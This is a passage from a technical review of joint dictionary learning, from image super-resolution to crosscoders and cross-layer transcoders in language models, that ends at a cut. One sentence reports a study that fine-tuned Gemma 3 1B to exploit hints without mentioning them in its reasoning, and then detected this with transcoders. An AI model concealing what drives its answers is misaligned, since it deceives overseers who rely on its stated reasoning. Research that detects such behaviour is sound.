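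They first trained on panels with paint on one side only. Let $X_1$ hold patches of photographs and $X_2$ the X-ray patches of the same places. A shared code $Z$ describes the structure visible in both, and a private code $V$ describes what only the X-ray shows, such as the wood of the panel:

$$\min\; \tfrac12\lVert X_1 - D_1 Z \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac12\lVert X_2 - D_2 Z - E V \rVert_2^2$$

Each column of $Z$ may have at most 10 nonzero entries and each column of $V$ at most 8. The columns of $E$ are the private directions. Stacking the two signals again gives a single dictionary, now with a block of zeros:

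$$\begin{bmatrix} X_1 \\ X_2 \end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix} D_1 & 0 \\ D_2 & E \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} Z \\ V \end{bmatrix}$$

A private latent is therefore a stacked latent whose direction is zero in one of the signals. Here the photographs have no private part, so anything that appears only in them, such as a change of colour, has to go into the shared code or the error. Multimodal super-resolution, which sharpens one type of image with the help of another, uses a similar model to represent both the similarities and differences between the two.

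No correct separation of the altarpiece X-rays existed for comparison, so Deligiannis and colleagues inspected the results by eye and measured how similar the two separated images were, taking low similarity as a sign of success. On one X-ray their method scored 0.17, and the better of two older methods scored 0.74. But two images can be very different and both be wrong, so a low score is weak evidence that the method found the true shared and private latents.

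Personalized dictionary learning comes with a guarantee on exactly this point. Liang, Al Kontar and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Dictionary Learning for Heterogeneous Datasets*, assume $N$ datasets, where dataset $i$ has a dictionary made of global directions $D^g$ that all datasets share and local directions $D_i^{l}$ of its own:

$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert X_i - D_i Z_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert Z_i \rVert_q \qquad\text{with}\qquad D_i = [\,D^g \;\; D_i^{l}\,]$$

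Here $q$ is 0 to penalize the number of active latents or 1 to penalize their total activation. Unlike the methods for paired signals, this method shares directions rather than codes, so the samples in different datasets need not correspond, but a shared feature must have the same direction in every dataset.

The theorem makes two assumptions about the true dictionaries. The first is incoherence, which means that no two directions in the same dataset's dictionary overlap by more than $\mu/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the directions. The second keeps local directions distinct from global ones by requiring that no unit vector lie within a distance $\beta$ of some local direction in every dataset at once, for a constant $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If such a vector existed, the local directions near it would amount to a global one.

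The algorithm starts from dictionaries that each dataset has learned independently. It draws a graph with one column of points per dataset and one point per direction, and connects neighbouring columns by lines whose lengths are the distances between directions. A shared direction then appears as a short path through all the columns. The algorithm finds the shortest path, averages the directions along it, removes them and repeats until it has the required number of global directions. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the largest error of any direction in the starting dictionary of dataset $i$, up to order and sign. The matching is correct if

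$$4\sum_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon_i \;\le\; \min\left\{\sqrt{2 - \frac{2\mu}{\sqrt{d}}},\; \beta\right\}$$

The proof compares path lengths. A path through the copies of one true global direction has length at most $2\sum_i \varepsilon_i$, because the copies differ only by their starting errors. Any other path includes a step between two directions that really differ. Incoherence or separation makes such a path at least as long as the right-hand side above minus twice the largest $\varepsilon_i$, so it is no shorter than a correct path. After the matching, the algorithm repeatedly refines each dataset's dictionary and averages the global parts. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the algorithms used on the individual datasets. For the global part, both the factor and the floor are averages over the datasets, so weak datasets benefit from strong ones.

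The theorem requires very accurate starting dictionaries. Since $\beta$ is less than 1, their errors must sum to less than 0.25. With ten datasets, the average error must be below 0.025, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.9997 with the true direction. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues retrained on synthetic data agreed with each other only to 0.935. So the theorem shows that very good separate dictionaries can be matched and improved, but not that joint training can fix poor ones. The algorithm must also be given the number of global directions in advance, and if that number is too high, it will label some local directions as global.

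Liang and colleagues nevertheless found that learning dictionaries together helped in practice, using synthetic data whose true directions were known. Each of the ten datasets had 200 samples and six directions, three global and three local. Joint and independent learning started from the same dictionaries and used the same basic algorithm. Independent learning failed to recover the global directions accurately for three of the datasets, while joint learning recovered them almost exactly for all ten.

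Borsoi, Usevich and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Coupled Tensor Decomposition for Multimodal Data Fusion*, prove a similar result for tensors. Each tensor is the sum of a common part, possibly seen at reduced resolution, and a private part. The result requires one tensor to have a unique decomposition on its own. For each of the three indices, some tensor must also determine the corresponding vectors at full resolution, and for at least one index this must be a different tensor from the first. For that index, no two of the common and private vectors being compared may be parallel. A component that appears in both tensors must then be common, because a private component would have no parallel counterpart in the other tensor. As in the dictionary theorem, private parts that happened to line up could not be distinguished from a shared part.

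### The cost of a false coupling

Joint training can make different things look alike if the signals don't share their codes. Veshki and Vorobyov fix the length of every direction at 1 in both signals, so no latent can be private to one signal. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 in the second signal and absent from the first, and one latent has to represent it. If the latent's activation is $t$, it leaves a squared error of $(1-t)^2$ in the second signal and adds a false contribution with squared size $t^2$ to the first. The sum is smallest at $t = 1/2$, so the dictionary reconstructs the feature at half its strength in the second signal and also adds it at half strength to the first.

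Semi-coupled learning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If nothing in the first code predicts the feature, an activation of $t$ adds a penalty of $\gamma t^2$. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best activation is then $t = 1/(1+\gamma)$, so stronger coupling further suppresses a feature that is new in the second signal.

| Coupling | What the signals share | A feature present only in the second signal |
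|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Can have its own latent |
| Learned map | A prediction of one code from the other | Can have its own latent, but with a reduced activation |
| Same active latents | Which latents are active | Can have a latent whose strength in the first signal is near zero |
| Identical codes, length 1 in each signal | The whole code | Appears in both signals |
| Shared and private parts | Part of the code | Can have a private latent |

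Fixing only the length of the whole stacked direction allows a latent to be zero in one signal, but under an L1 penalty it risks merging two concepts into one latent. Suppose an early layer represents names of pathogens, a late layer represents the decision to refuse, and the two usually occur together in the training data. Their stacked directions are at right angles, since each is zero where the other is not. The penalty is then lower if one latent combines them than if each has its own, as with absorption in a single dictionary. The combined latent would look like one concept that is present at both layers and changes direction between them.

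### A code from both signals or from one

Even where the assumption of shared codes is correct, a joint code can depend on information that one of the signals lacks. Training on stacked data finds the code that best explains both signals. In super-resolution, however, the high-resolution image is what the user wants to find, so the method has to compute the code from the low-resolution image alone:

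$$\arg\min_z \lVert x_1 - D_1 z \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_2 - D_2 z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z \rVert_1 \;\;\ne\;\; \arg\min_z \lVert x_1 - D_1 z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z \rVert_1 \quad\text{in general}$$

The features with cosines 0.95 and 0.10 show why. Suppose one of them is active with strength 1. At the first layer, where their directions nearly coincide, projecting the signal onto the two directions gives scores of 1 and 0.95, so a little noise can reverse their order. In the stack, the scores are 1 and 0.525. The joint code identifies the right feature much more reliably, but most of the evidence comes from the other layer. If the two directions were identical at the first layer, the joint code could still identify the feature, but nobody could identify it from the first layer alone. The information from the other layer both widens the angle and causes the mismatch between the codes.

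Yang, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Coupled Dictionary Training for Image Super-Resolution*, changed the objective to deal with this. They require that the code computed from the low-resolution patch alone reconstruct the high-resolution patch. In outline, with $i$ running over the training pairs, the problem is

$$\min_{D_1,\,D_2} \sum_i \lVert x_{2,i} - D_2 z_i \rVert_2^2 \qquad\text{where}\qquad z_i = \arg\min_z \lVert x_{1,i} - D_1 z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z \rVert_1$$

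This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. It is harder to solve than the stacked problem because every change to $D_1$ also changes the codes. The advantage is that training uses the same codes as the finished method. In this literature, "coupled" training sometimes means specifically this approach, not the "joint" training of 2010.

Sahraee-Ardakan and Joneidi (2017), in *Joint Dictionary Learning for Example-Based Image Super-Resolution*, chose a simpler remedy. They train $D_1$ on the low-resolution patches alone, keep its codes $Z$, and then find the high-resolution dictionary by ordinary least squares:

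$$D_2 = X_2 Z^\top (Z Z^\top)^{-1}$$

Every code can then be computed from the first signal. In a language model, one could similarly train an SAE at one layer, then find which directions at another layer correlate with its latents. But the SAE would be fitted only to the first layer, so nothing in its training would lead it to include a feature that appears only at the other. He et al. make the same criticism of an earlier two-step method for images, which fits the low-resolution patches well but not the high-resolution ones.

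The two-step method improved enlarged images only slightly. On five test images, Sahraee-Ardakan and Joneidi raised the average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of squared error, from 29.93 to 30.02 decibels, which means about 2% less squared error. Their method did slightly worse on one of the five images, and they could see no difference in the example they printed. So the mismatch seems to matter little for the quality of enlarged images, at least in this comparison. It could matter much more to a researcher who wants to know which latents one layer can support, because two different codes can produce almost the same image.

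Image quality also reveals little about whether a dictionary is correct. When He and colleagues let their method choose the number of latents, it reduced them from 1,024 to 771. A version fixed at 1,024 had the same error and sparsity, so neither measure could show which dictionary was closer to the truth. This hardly matters for super-resolution, since either dictionary produces the image. Of the dictionary methods described here, only personalized dictionary learning was tested against known true directions, and that test used six perpendicular directions in six dimensions, without superposition.

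## How are dictionaries trained jointly across a model's layers?

Coupled dictionaries for images usually link two signals, but a language model has an activation vector for each token after every layer, so there may be 18 or 26 signals to link. A multi-layer SAE gives each latent the same direction at every layer, while a crosscoder gives each latent a single activation shared across layers. A cross-layer transcoder uses latents from early layers to predict what later layers add to the residual stream.

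### One direction at every layer

The simplest design ignores which layer a vector came from. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on the residual stream after every layer. A model with $L$ layers then supplies $L$ training examples per token, and the same weights encode and decode all of them:

$$z_\ell = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\mathrm{out}} z_\ell + b_{\mathrm{out}}, \qquad \ell = 1,\dots,L$$

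Here $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest activations, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. The loss is the squared error divided by the variance of the input, plus a small term that revives dead latents. Without the division, the later layers would dominate training, because activation vectors grow longer with depth.

All layers share the same weights, but each layer $\ell$ has its own code $z_\ell$. A latent can therefore be active at layer 3 and inactive at layer 4, but its direction is the same at both. By this test, two layers share a feature if they represent it in the same direction. Training takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same tokens.

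### One activation at every layer

The crosscoder does the reverse. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it in a note from Anthropic that they described as preliminary work. It is the stacked dictionary of the previous section with an encoder added. The encoder reads all layers at once and computes one code per token, and each layer has its own decoder:

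$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{\mathrm{in}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{in}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\mathrm{out}}^{\ell}\, z + b_{\mathrm{out}}^{\ell}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If $d_j^\ell$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$ at layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert d_j^\ell \rVert_2$$

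The decoder vectors have no fixed length, so a latent's vector can be long at one layer and almost zero at another. Researchers use these lengths, called decoder norms, to infer which layers the latent is present in.

Crosscoders are designed partly to remove duplicate latents. Suppose two features are in the residual stream at five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third feature that is present at the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents, one per feature per layer, and an ideal crosscoder would need three. Crosscoders are also meant to handle cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each write part of one feature. A dictionary trained on a single layer would then capture only part of how the feature is built.

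The penalty sums a latent's lengths at each layer. A latent with length 1 at all 18 layers of a model therefore adds as much to the loss, per unit of activation, as 18 latents of length 1 in 18 separate SAEs. If the penalty used the length of the whole stacked direction instead, the latent would add only $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2, and training would favor latents spread over many layers. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum because it keeps the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and is better at revealing latents specific to one layer.

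With the sum, the penalty also no longer favors merging a pathogen latent at an early layer with a refusal latent at a late one, because it is the same whether they are merged or separate. Merging would still free a latent for other uses, so training might still merge them if the dictionary is small.

Lindsey and colleagues call this basic version "acausal", because the activation of a latent can depend on layers that come after the one it helps to reconstruct. This is a drawback for claims about location. As with the blurred and sharp images, the joint code may recognise a feature at layer 5 only because of evidence from layer 15. A weakly causal crosscoder avoids this by assigning each latent $j$ a layer $s_j$. The latent reads from that layer alone and helps to reconstruct it and all later ones:

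$$z_j = \sigma\big(w_j^\top h_{s_j} + b_j\big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = b_{\mathrm{out}}^{\ell} + \sum_{j:\, s_j \le \ell} z_j\, d_j^\ell$$

If such a latent is active, the information needed to activate it was available at layer $s_j$. A strictly causal version predicts only activations that the model computes after the latent's input.

### Predicting what later layers write

The best-known strictly causal design is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An ordinary transcoder reads the input of one MLP and predicts that MLP's output through a sparse code. In a CLT, the latents that read at one layer also help to predict the MLP outputs of all later layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute

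$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{in}}^{\ell} h'_\ell\big), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{s=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{out}}^{s\to\ell} z_s$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state that the MLP of layer $\ell$ reads, $\hat y_\ell$ is the predicted output of that MLP, and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert y_\ell - \hat y_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} \tanh\big(c\, \lVert d_{\ell,j} \rVert\, z_{\ell,j}\big)$$

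with $d_{\ell,j}$ the stacked decoder vectors of latent $j$ of layer $\ell$, and $c$ a constant. The hyperbolic tangent levels off at 1, so for strongly active latents the penalty is close to a count. This penalty uses the stacked length, so it does give a discount for writing to many layers.

A CLT needs a separate decoder for every pair of an earlier and a later layer. Barez and colleagues calculate that, with $ed$ latents per layer and a residual stream of dimension $d$, it has $\tfrac{1}{2}ed^2(L^2+3L)$ weights. Separate transcoders would have $2ed^2L$, so for the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, the CLT is about seven times as large. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with two million latents for this model would take about 210 hours on an H100, an AI processor.

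Joint training shortens the description of the model's computation. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen, which the CLT replaced with latents at layer 1. Such chains may reflect amplification, since the residual stream grows with depth in many models and a layer has to write a feature again to keep it from being drowned out.

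The shorter description can misstate the model's steps. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The CLT's graph omits this exchange, and Ameisen and colleagues consider the graph unfaithful if the model does work that way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes Boolean functions through known steps. The CLT can rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of one-step computations, and common sparsity penalties favor this.

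Suppose layer 1 computes "A and B", and layer 2 combines the result with C. A faithful CLT has two active latents when all three are true. But A, B and C are all already in the residual stream at layer 1, so a single latent there can detect all three and write the outputs of both layers. This solution is sparser, but it leaves out the intermediate step. For example, a latent for "smallpox" at layer 1 might appear to trigger a refusal directly, even though the model first computed the general concept of a dangerous pathogen.

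Palit and colleagues used CLTs to trace most of the toxicity signal in Gemma-2-2B to two first-layer latents. In a CLT, everything such a latent contributes to later MLP outputs counts as coming from layer 1. The finding is therefore good evidence that information available at layer 1 predicts the signal, but weaker evidence that later layers do little further processing of it.

### What it means for a feature to persist

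Each design has its own test for "the same feature", and therefore its own idea of persistence. Suppose the MLP of layer 2 writes a feature into the residual stream. In one case nothing changes it afterwards. In the other, the MLP of layer 4 erases the old direction and writes the feature in a new one. If training went perfectly, the dictionaries would show this:

| Design | Test for "the same feature" | Direction never changes | Layer 4 changes the direction |
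|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | Same direction | One latent is active from layer 2 on | One latent stops at layer 4 and another starts |
| Crosscoder | Active on the same tokens | One latent with a constant direction from layer 2 on | One latent whose direction changes at layer 4 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Predictable from the same earlier latent | One latent that writes at layer 2 only | One latent that writes at layers 2 and 4 |

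In the second case, the multi-layer SAE would show one feature disappearing and another appearing, while the crosscoder would show a single feature persisting. The CLT is the easiest to misread because it models what MLPs write to the residual stream, not what the stream contains. A latent with no decoder weights after layer 2 may therefore represent a feature that stays in the stream through the final layer.

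### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separately trained SAEs. They used the same sparsity weight $\lambda$ for both and rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally. The crosscoder reached a much lower loss than the SAEs with the same total number of latents, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss.

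The two results are consistent because a crosscoder latent takes more compute to train than an SAE latent. Each crosscoder latent has weights at all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with $F$ latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with $F$ latents each. If both methods train for the same number of steps, a twofold difference in compute means that one crosscoder latent is equivalent to roughly nine SAE latents.

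So the separate dictionaries contained a lot of repetition. But the comparison shows only that activations at different layers are linearly related. This would happen if one feature were carried through the model, or if two different features nearly always occurred together.

The crosscoder's advantage looked much bigger when Lindsey and colleagues counted all the active latents needed to describe the whole model. Some of this increase comes from the counting method, since a latent present at 18 layers counts once in a crosscoder, while its equivalents in separate SAEs count 18 times. They acknowledge that grouping similar SAE latents after training might achieve the same in theory, but they expect the randomness of SAE training to make this difficult in practice.

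Limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers reduces compute, but the loss improved about evenly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, and no smaller window captured most of the benefit. Weakly causal crosscoders used compute slightly more efficiently than acausal ones and slightly less efficiently than separate SAEs, but they needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal version. Part of that gap may arise because the acausal encoder can use evidence from later layers, which the weakly causal encoder cannot.

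### Latents that fade and directions that drift

In a random sample of 50 latents from the crosscoder, most had a decoder norm that peaked at one layer and declined on either side. The decline was sometimes sudden but more often gradual, and many latents kept a substantial norm at most or all layers. If separate dictionaries were compared by a strict matching rule, a latent that fades gradually would probably seem to appear at one layer and disappear at another.

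A gradual rise in decoder norms might come from cross-layer superposition, or from one layer computing the whole feature and the next ones amplifying it. Lindsey and colleagues say that decoder norms can't distinguish these cases. Norms can also overstate how widely a latent is spread across layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that only one or two layers typically drive a latent's activation, even when its norms are similar across layers.

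For most latents, the direction also drifted substantially between layers, even where the norm stayed high, though the directions remained much more alike than chance would predict. The amount of drift varied a lot between latents. One kept a stable direction wherever it was strong, while another was present throughout the model but changed direction quickly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual connections do not simply pass these features along. If they are right, a method that identifies features by direction will miss many cases where a feature continues into another layer.

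### Before and after an MLP

A smaller experiment suggests where the drift comes from. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on two signals from a single layer, the residual stream before the MLP and the output that the MLP adds to it. The encoder read only the first signal, and the decoders had to reconstruct both. For each latent they then compared the lengths of its two decoder directions, which amounts to asking what share of the total is in the MLP's output:

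$$r_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{out}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{pre}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{out}} \rVert}$$

The latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, those present in both signals, and those present only in its output. The last group looks like features that the MLP computes. Because the encoder reads only the earlier signal, a researcher can also find which earlier latents activate one of these new latents, by multiplying the new latent's encoder direction with the earlier latents' decoder directions and activations. The new latent often stood for an abstract concept, and its strongest inputs stood for specific instances of it. For example, one new latent responded to words for uniqueness, and its inputs each responded to a particular word, such as "special" or "exceptional". This resembles the step from "smallpox" and "Ebola" to "dangerous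 pathogen", though the evidence is anecdotal.

For the shared latents, with $r_j$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the correlation between the two directions was positive on average, but it was low and varied widely. Many features therefore seem to pass through an MLP that adds a copy of them in a different direction.

A little arithmetic shows how far this could turn a feature. Let it start with length 1, and let each later MLP add a vector half as long, at right angles to everything already there. After $n$ MLPs, the cosine between the new total and the original direction is

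$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n/4}}$$

The feature has rotated 45 degrees after four MLPs and 60 degrees after twelve, although no layer has removed anything. A probe trained at the first layer could still detect the feature at the last if nothing else interferes.

### When the layer depends on the token

Lawson and colleagues found that, on individual prompts, many latents in their multi-layer SAE were active at only one layer. They had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers. Activation vectors at adjacent layers were similar, and more so in larger models.

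To measure this, they turned each latent's activations on a token into a distribution over layers. The probability of layer $\ell$, for latent $j$ and token $t$, is the latent's activation at that layer divided by its total over all layers. Its variance is zero if the latent is active at a single layer. Pooling all tokens gives a second, wider distribution for the latent, and the two are related by

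$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid j) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid j,t)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_t\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid j,t]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the spread within a token, and the second is the spread between tokens. A latent that is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another has a variance of 0 within each token and 9 overall.

Real latents were close to this extreme. The spread within a token made up about 1 to 10% of a latent's variance. Lawson and colleagues describe the gap as about two orders of magnitude, though at 10% the difference is only tenfold. The pooled variance of a single latent was also large, at 54 to 88% of the variance over all latents together. So a typical latent is active at only a few layers on any given token, often just one, but those layers vary between tokens.

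Drift can explain why each latent is active at so few layers. As a feature's direction changes across layers, a latent with a fixed direction captures less of it, and other latents must represent the rest. The SAE also standardises each vector before encoding it and, in the main experiments, kept only the 32 largest activations. A feature that stays the same while the residual stream grows may therefore be missing from the SAE's output even though the model still represents it. A multi-layer SAE would then use several latents, active at successive layers, for a feature that a crosscoder describes as one latent with a drifting direction.

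Lawson and colleagues tested one version of this idea. They applied a "tuned lens", a learned transformation for each layer that maps its activations towards the form they take at the last layer, and trained new SAEs on the result. If all features drifted by the same rotation, this should have made latents persist across more layers. The spread within a token did increase, but the pooled share fell to about 37 to 41%, and the overall pattern stayed the same. This agrees with the crosscoder result that different latents drift in different ways. But the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, so it may not be the right correction for drift.

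Drift doesn't explain why the layer where a feature is active changes from token to token. The model may represent a concept in an early layer when a word names it, and in a later layer when it has to gather the concept from context through attention. Alternatively, two layers may use the same direction for unrelated features, since the design makes layers share directions but doesn't require a direction to mean the same thing in each layer.

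A crosscoder cannot show this variation, because it computes one activation per token and a latent's profile over layers is the same for every token. Suppose a feature appears at layer 4 on half of the tokens and at layer 8 on the other half, and then persists. If a single latent represents it with the same activation on all of them, the best decoder norm at layers 4 to 7 is half the norm at layer 8. The profile then rises gradually, although the feature appeared abruptly on every token. Some of the fading that Lindsey and colleagues saw could come from this kind of averaging.

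Lawson and colleagues first tried stacking the layers into one long vector, as a crosscoder does, and gave it up partly for this reason. They also doubted that one code should describe both early layers, which mostly represent the token itself, and late layers, which represent its context. Their design is better for finding the layer at which a model recognises a particular request as harmful, because its activations differ by layer, but a crosscoder is better for following a feature whose direction changes.

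### Joint dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now also apply these designs to things other than layers. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots of a model during training to see when features emerge. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) studies a transformer with several parallel residual streams. Measured by decoder norm, its crosscoder latents were concentrated in one stream in the earliest layers and in another from layer 4 onwards. Separate measurements of how the model reads from and writes to the streams showed the same pattern. *ChronoLens* (2026) compares languages and historical periods. It accepts a crosscoder's result only if the crosscoder finds at least twice as many condition-specific latents as a null version does, because training can make shared latents look condition-specific.

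CLTs have spread more slowly, which Barez and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training them at scale and using them in practice. They also warn that the best-known measure of accuracy comes from a small model. In that test, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with a CLT, and the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the prompts. When the model refused a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling, they could not trace where the refusal came from, because almost everything at the scrambled tokens was reconstruction error.

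*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training CLTs, has made them easier to obtain, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) extends them to image models. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning the hints in its written reasoning. They then used CLTs trained on the original model as anomaly detectors on the fine-tuned one.

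A joint dictionary can reconstruct some layers much worse than others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained an acausal crosscoder on 17 points in a model with 33 million parameters. The reconstruction scored above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last, on a scale where deleting all latents at a layer scores 0 and the intact model scores 1. The dictionary was very small, with 1,536 latents for all 17 points. Still, if a concept seemed to be missing from the last layer of such a crosscoder, poor reconstruction would be an obvious possible cause.

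Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is the largest open collection. It includes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, weakly causal crosscoders for four layers of each, and CLTs for the two smallest. Its crosscoders differ from Anthropic's in a way that matters for locating concepts. Their penalty depends on the number of active latents, and a latent that spans four layers counts only once. Spreading a latent over several layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than under Anthropic's 2024 loss, as does merging two concepts that usually occur together at different layers.

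These crosscoders are also not purely joint, because McDougall and colleagues started from the separately trained SAEs. Training from scratch would have required too much compute. Combining latents from several layers produced duplicates, so they went through the SAEs in order, starting with the earliest layer. For each latent they chose, they excluded the most similar latents in later SAEs, measuring similarity by the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction.

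Like a multi-layer SAE, this procedure assumes that a feature keeps roughly the same direction across layers. If the direction changes enough, the check could fail to detect the feature's later version, which would then enter the crosscoder as a second latent. Training could correct this, but the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, so some features may remain split in the joint dictionary as they were across the separate SAEs. McDougall and colleagues list matching persistent features across adjacent layers as an open problem.

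## Do separately trained dictionaries create false births and deaths?

Some births and deaths must be false, because two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model also differ. How many are false is still an open question. In GPT-2 small, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in the later layers. A strict matching rule explains part of this turnover, and the randomness of training probably explains another part, but the published measurements don't separate either from real changes in the model.

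### The GPT-2 counts

These counts come from Balcells and colleagues, who required a correlation of at least 0.95 between the activations of two latents in adjacent layers. Some chains of latents pass this test many times in a row. One chain, for "panic" and similar words, starts in the first dictionary and continues for six steps, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

An experimenter set the threshold by looking at pairs of latents whose correlation was near some value, judging from their labels whether they meant the same thing, and raising or lowering the value accordingly. GPT-3.5 had written the labels, and some were wrong. It described one latent as responding to words about padding or cushioning, but the latent responded to "pad" and "pads" and had a correlation of 0.99 with its successor. Errors like this make equivalent latents look different, which pushes the threshold up.

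A short calculation shows how strict 0.95 is. Suppose two latents are either on or off and are rarely on. If they are on for $n_A$ and $n_B$ tokens and share $n_{AB}$ of these, their correlation is approximately

$$\frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A\, n_B}}$$

If the second latent fires on 90% of the first one's tokens and nowhere else, the correlation is $\sqrt{0.9}$, or 0.949. Under the rule, this counts as a death and a birth, even though the two latents might have the same direction and differ only in how readily they fire. Two independently trained encoders could easily differ by that much.

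### The search for vanished features

Balcells and colleagues found no trace of the vanished latents in the next SAE's reconstruction error, but they searched only along the old decoder directions. Suppose the feature behind such a latent is still present with strength $a$, but now along the direction $d'$ instead of $d$, and the next SAE misses it completely. The measured error is then

$$a\, d^\top d' = a\cos\theta$$

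where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. A feature that has turned by 60 degrees shows up at half its strength, and one that has turned by 90 degrees doesn't show up at all. How the feature turned matters too. If an MLP merely adds a copy in a new direction, the old component stays in the residual stream and the check can still find it. A feature escapes if the layer removes the old component while writing the new one.

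The check also covered fewer latents than the counts did. It included a latent only if, for every latent in the next dictionary, the old latent was active on fewer than 40% of the tokens where the new one fired. This excludes any latent that had split cleanly, since a narrower successor would fire almost only where the old latent did. It also excludes a latent whose best successor correlated at 0.9 with it, although the main count includes it among the deaths. So the check provides little evidence about latents that narrowly miss the 0.95 threshold.

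### Two dictionaries for one layer

Researchers can measure how often a matching rule produces false deaths by training two dictionaries on the same layer. If a latent in one has no counterpart in the other, the mismatch comes from how the dictionaries were trained.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

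The unshared latents often had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activations well (a score of 0.865, where 1 is perfect), but its partner in the other dictionary was unrelated. A researcher who found such a latent at layer 7 but not at layer 6 would have no reason to suspect a false birth.

Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of being shared with each other SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, because $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. Latents must therefore differ a lot in how reliably training finds them.

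Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual latents reappear in separately trained SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of which could be active at a time. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of them, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

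Deleting the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable latents, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. This is mildly reassuring for a search for hazardous concepts, because they are more like the meaning of a phrase than a string of letters.

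Unstable latents still have structure. Together they lie in a region with fewer dimensions than the stable ones do, and the region found in one run closely fits the unstable latents of other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern in synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the days of the week on a circle, each training run finds a different set of directions. A death can therefore mean that the next dictionary describes the same region with different directions.

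### Deaths in an unchanged model

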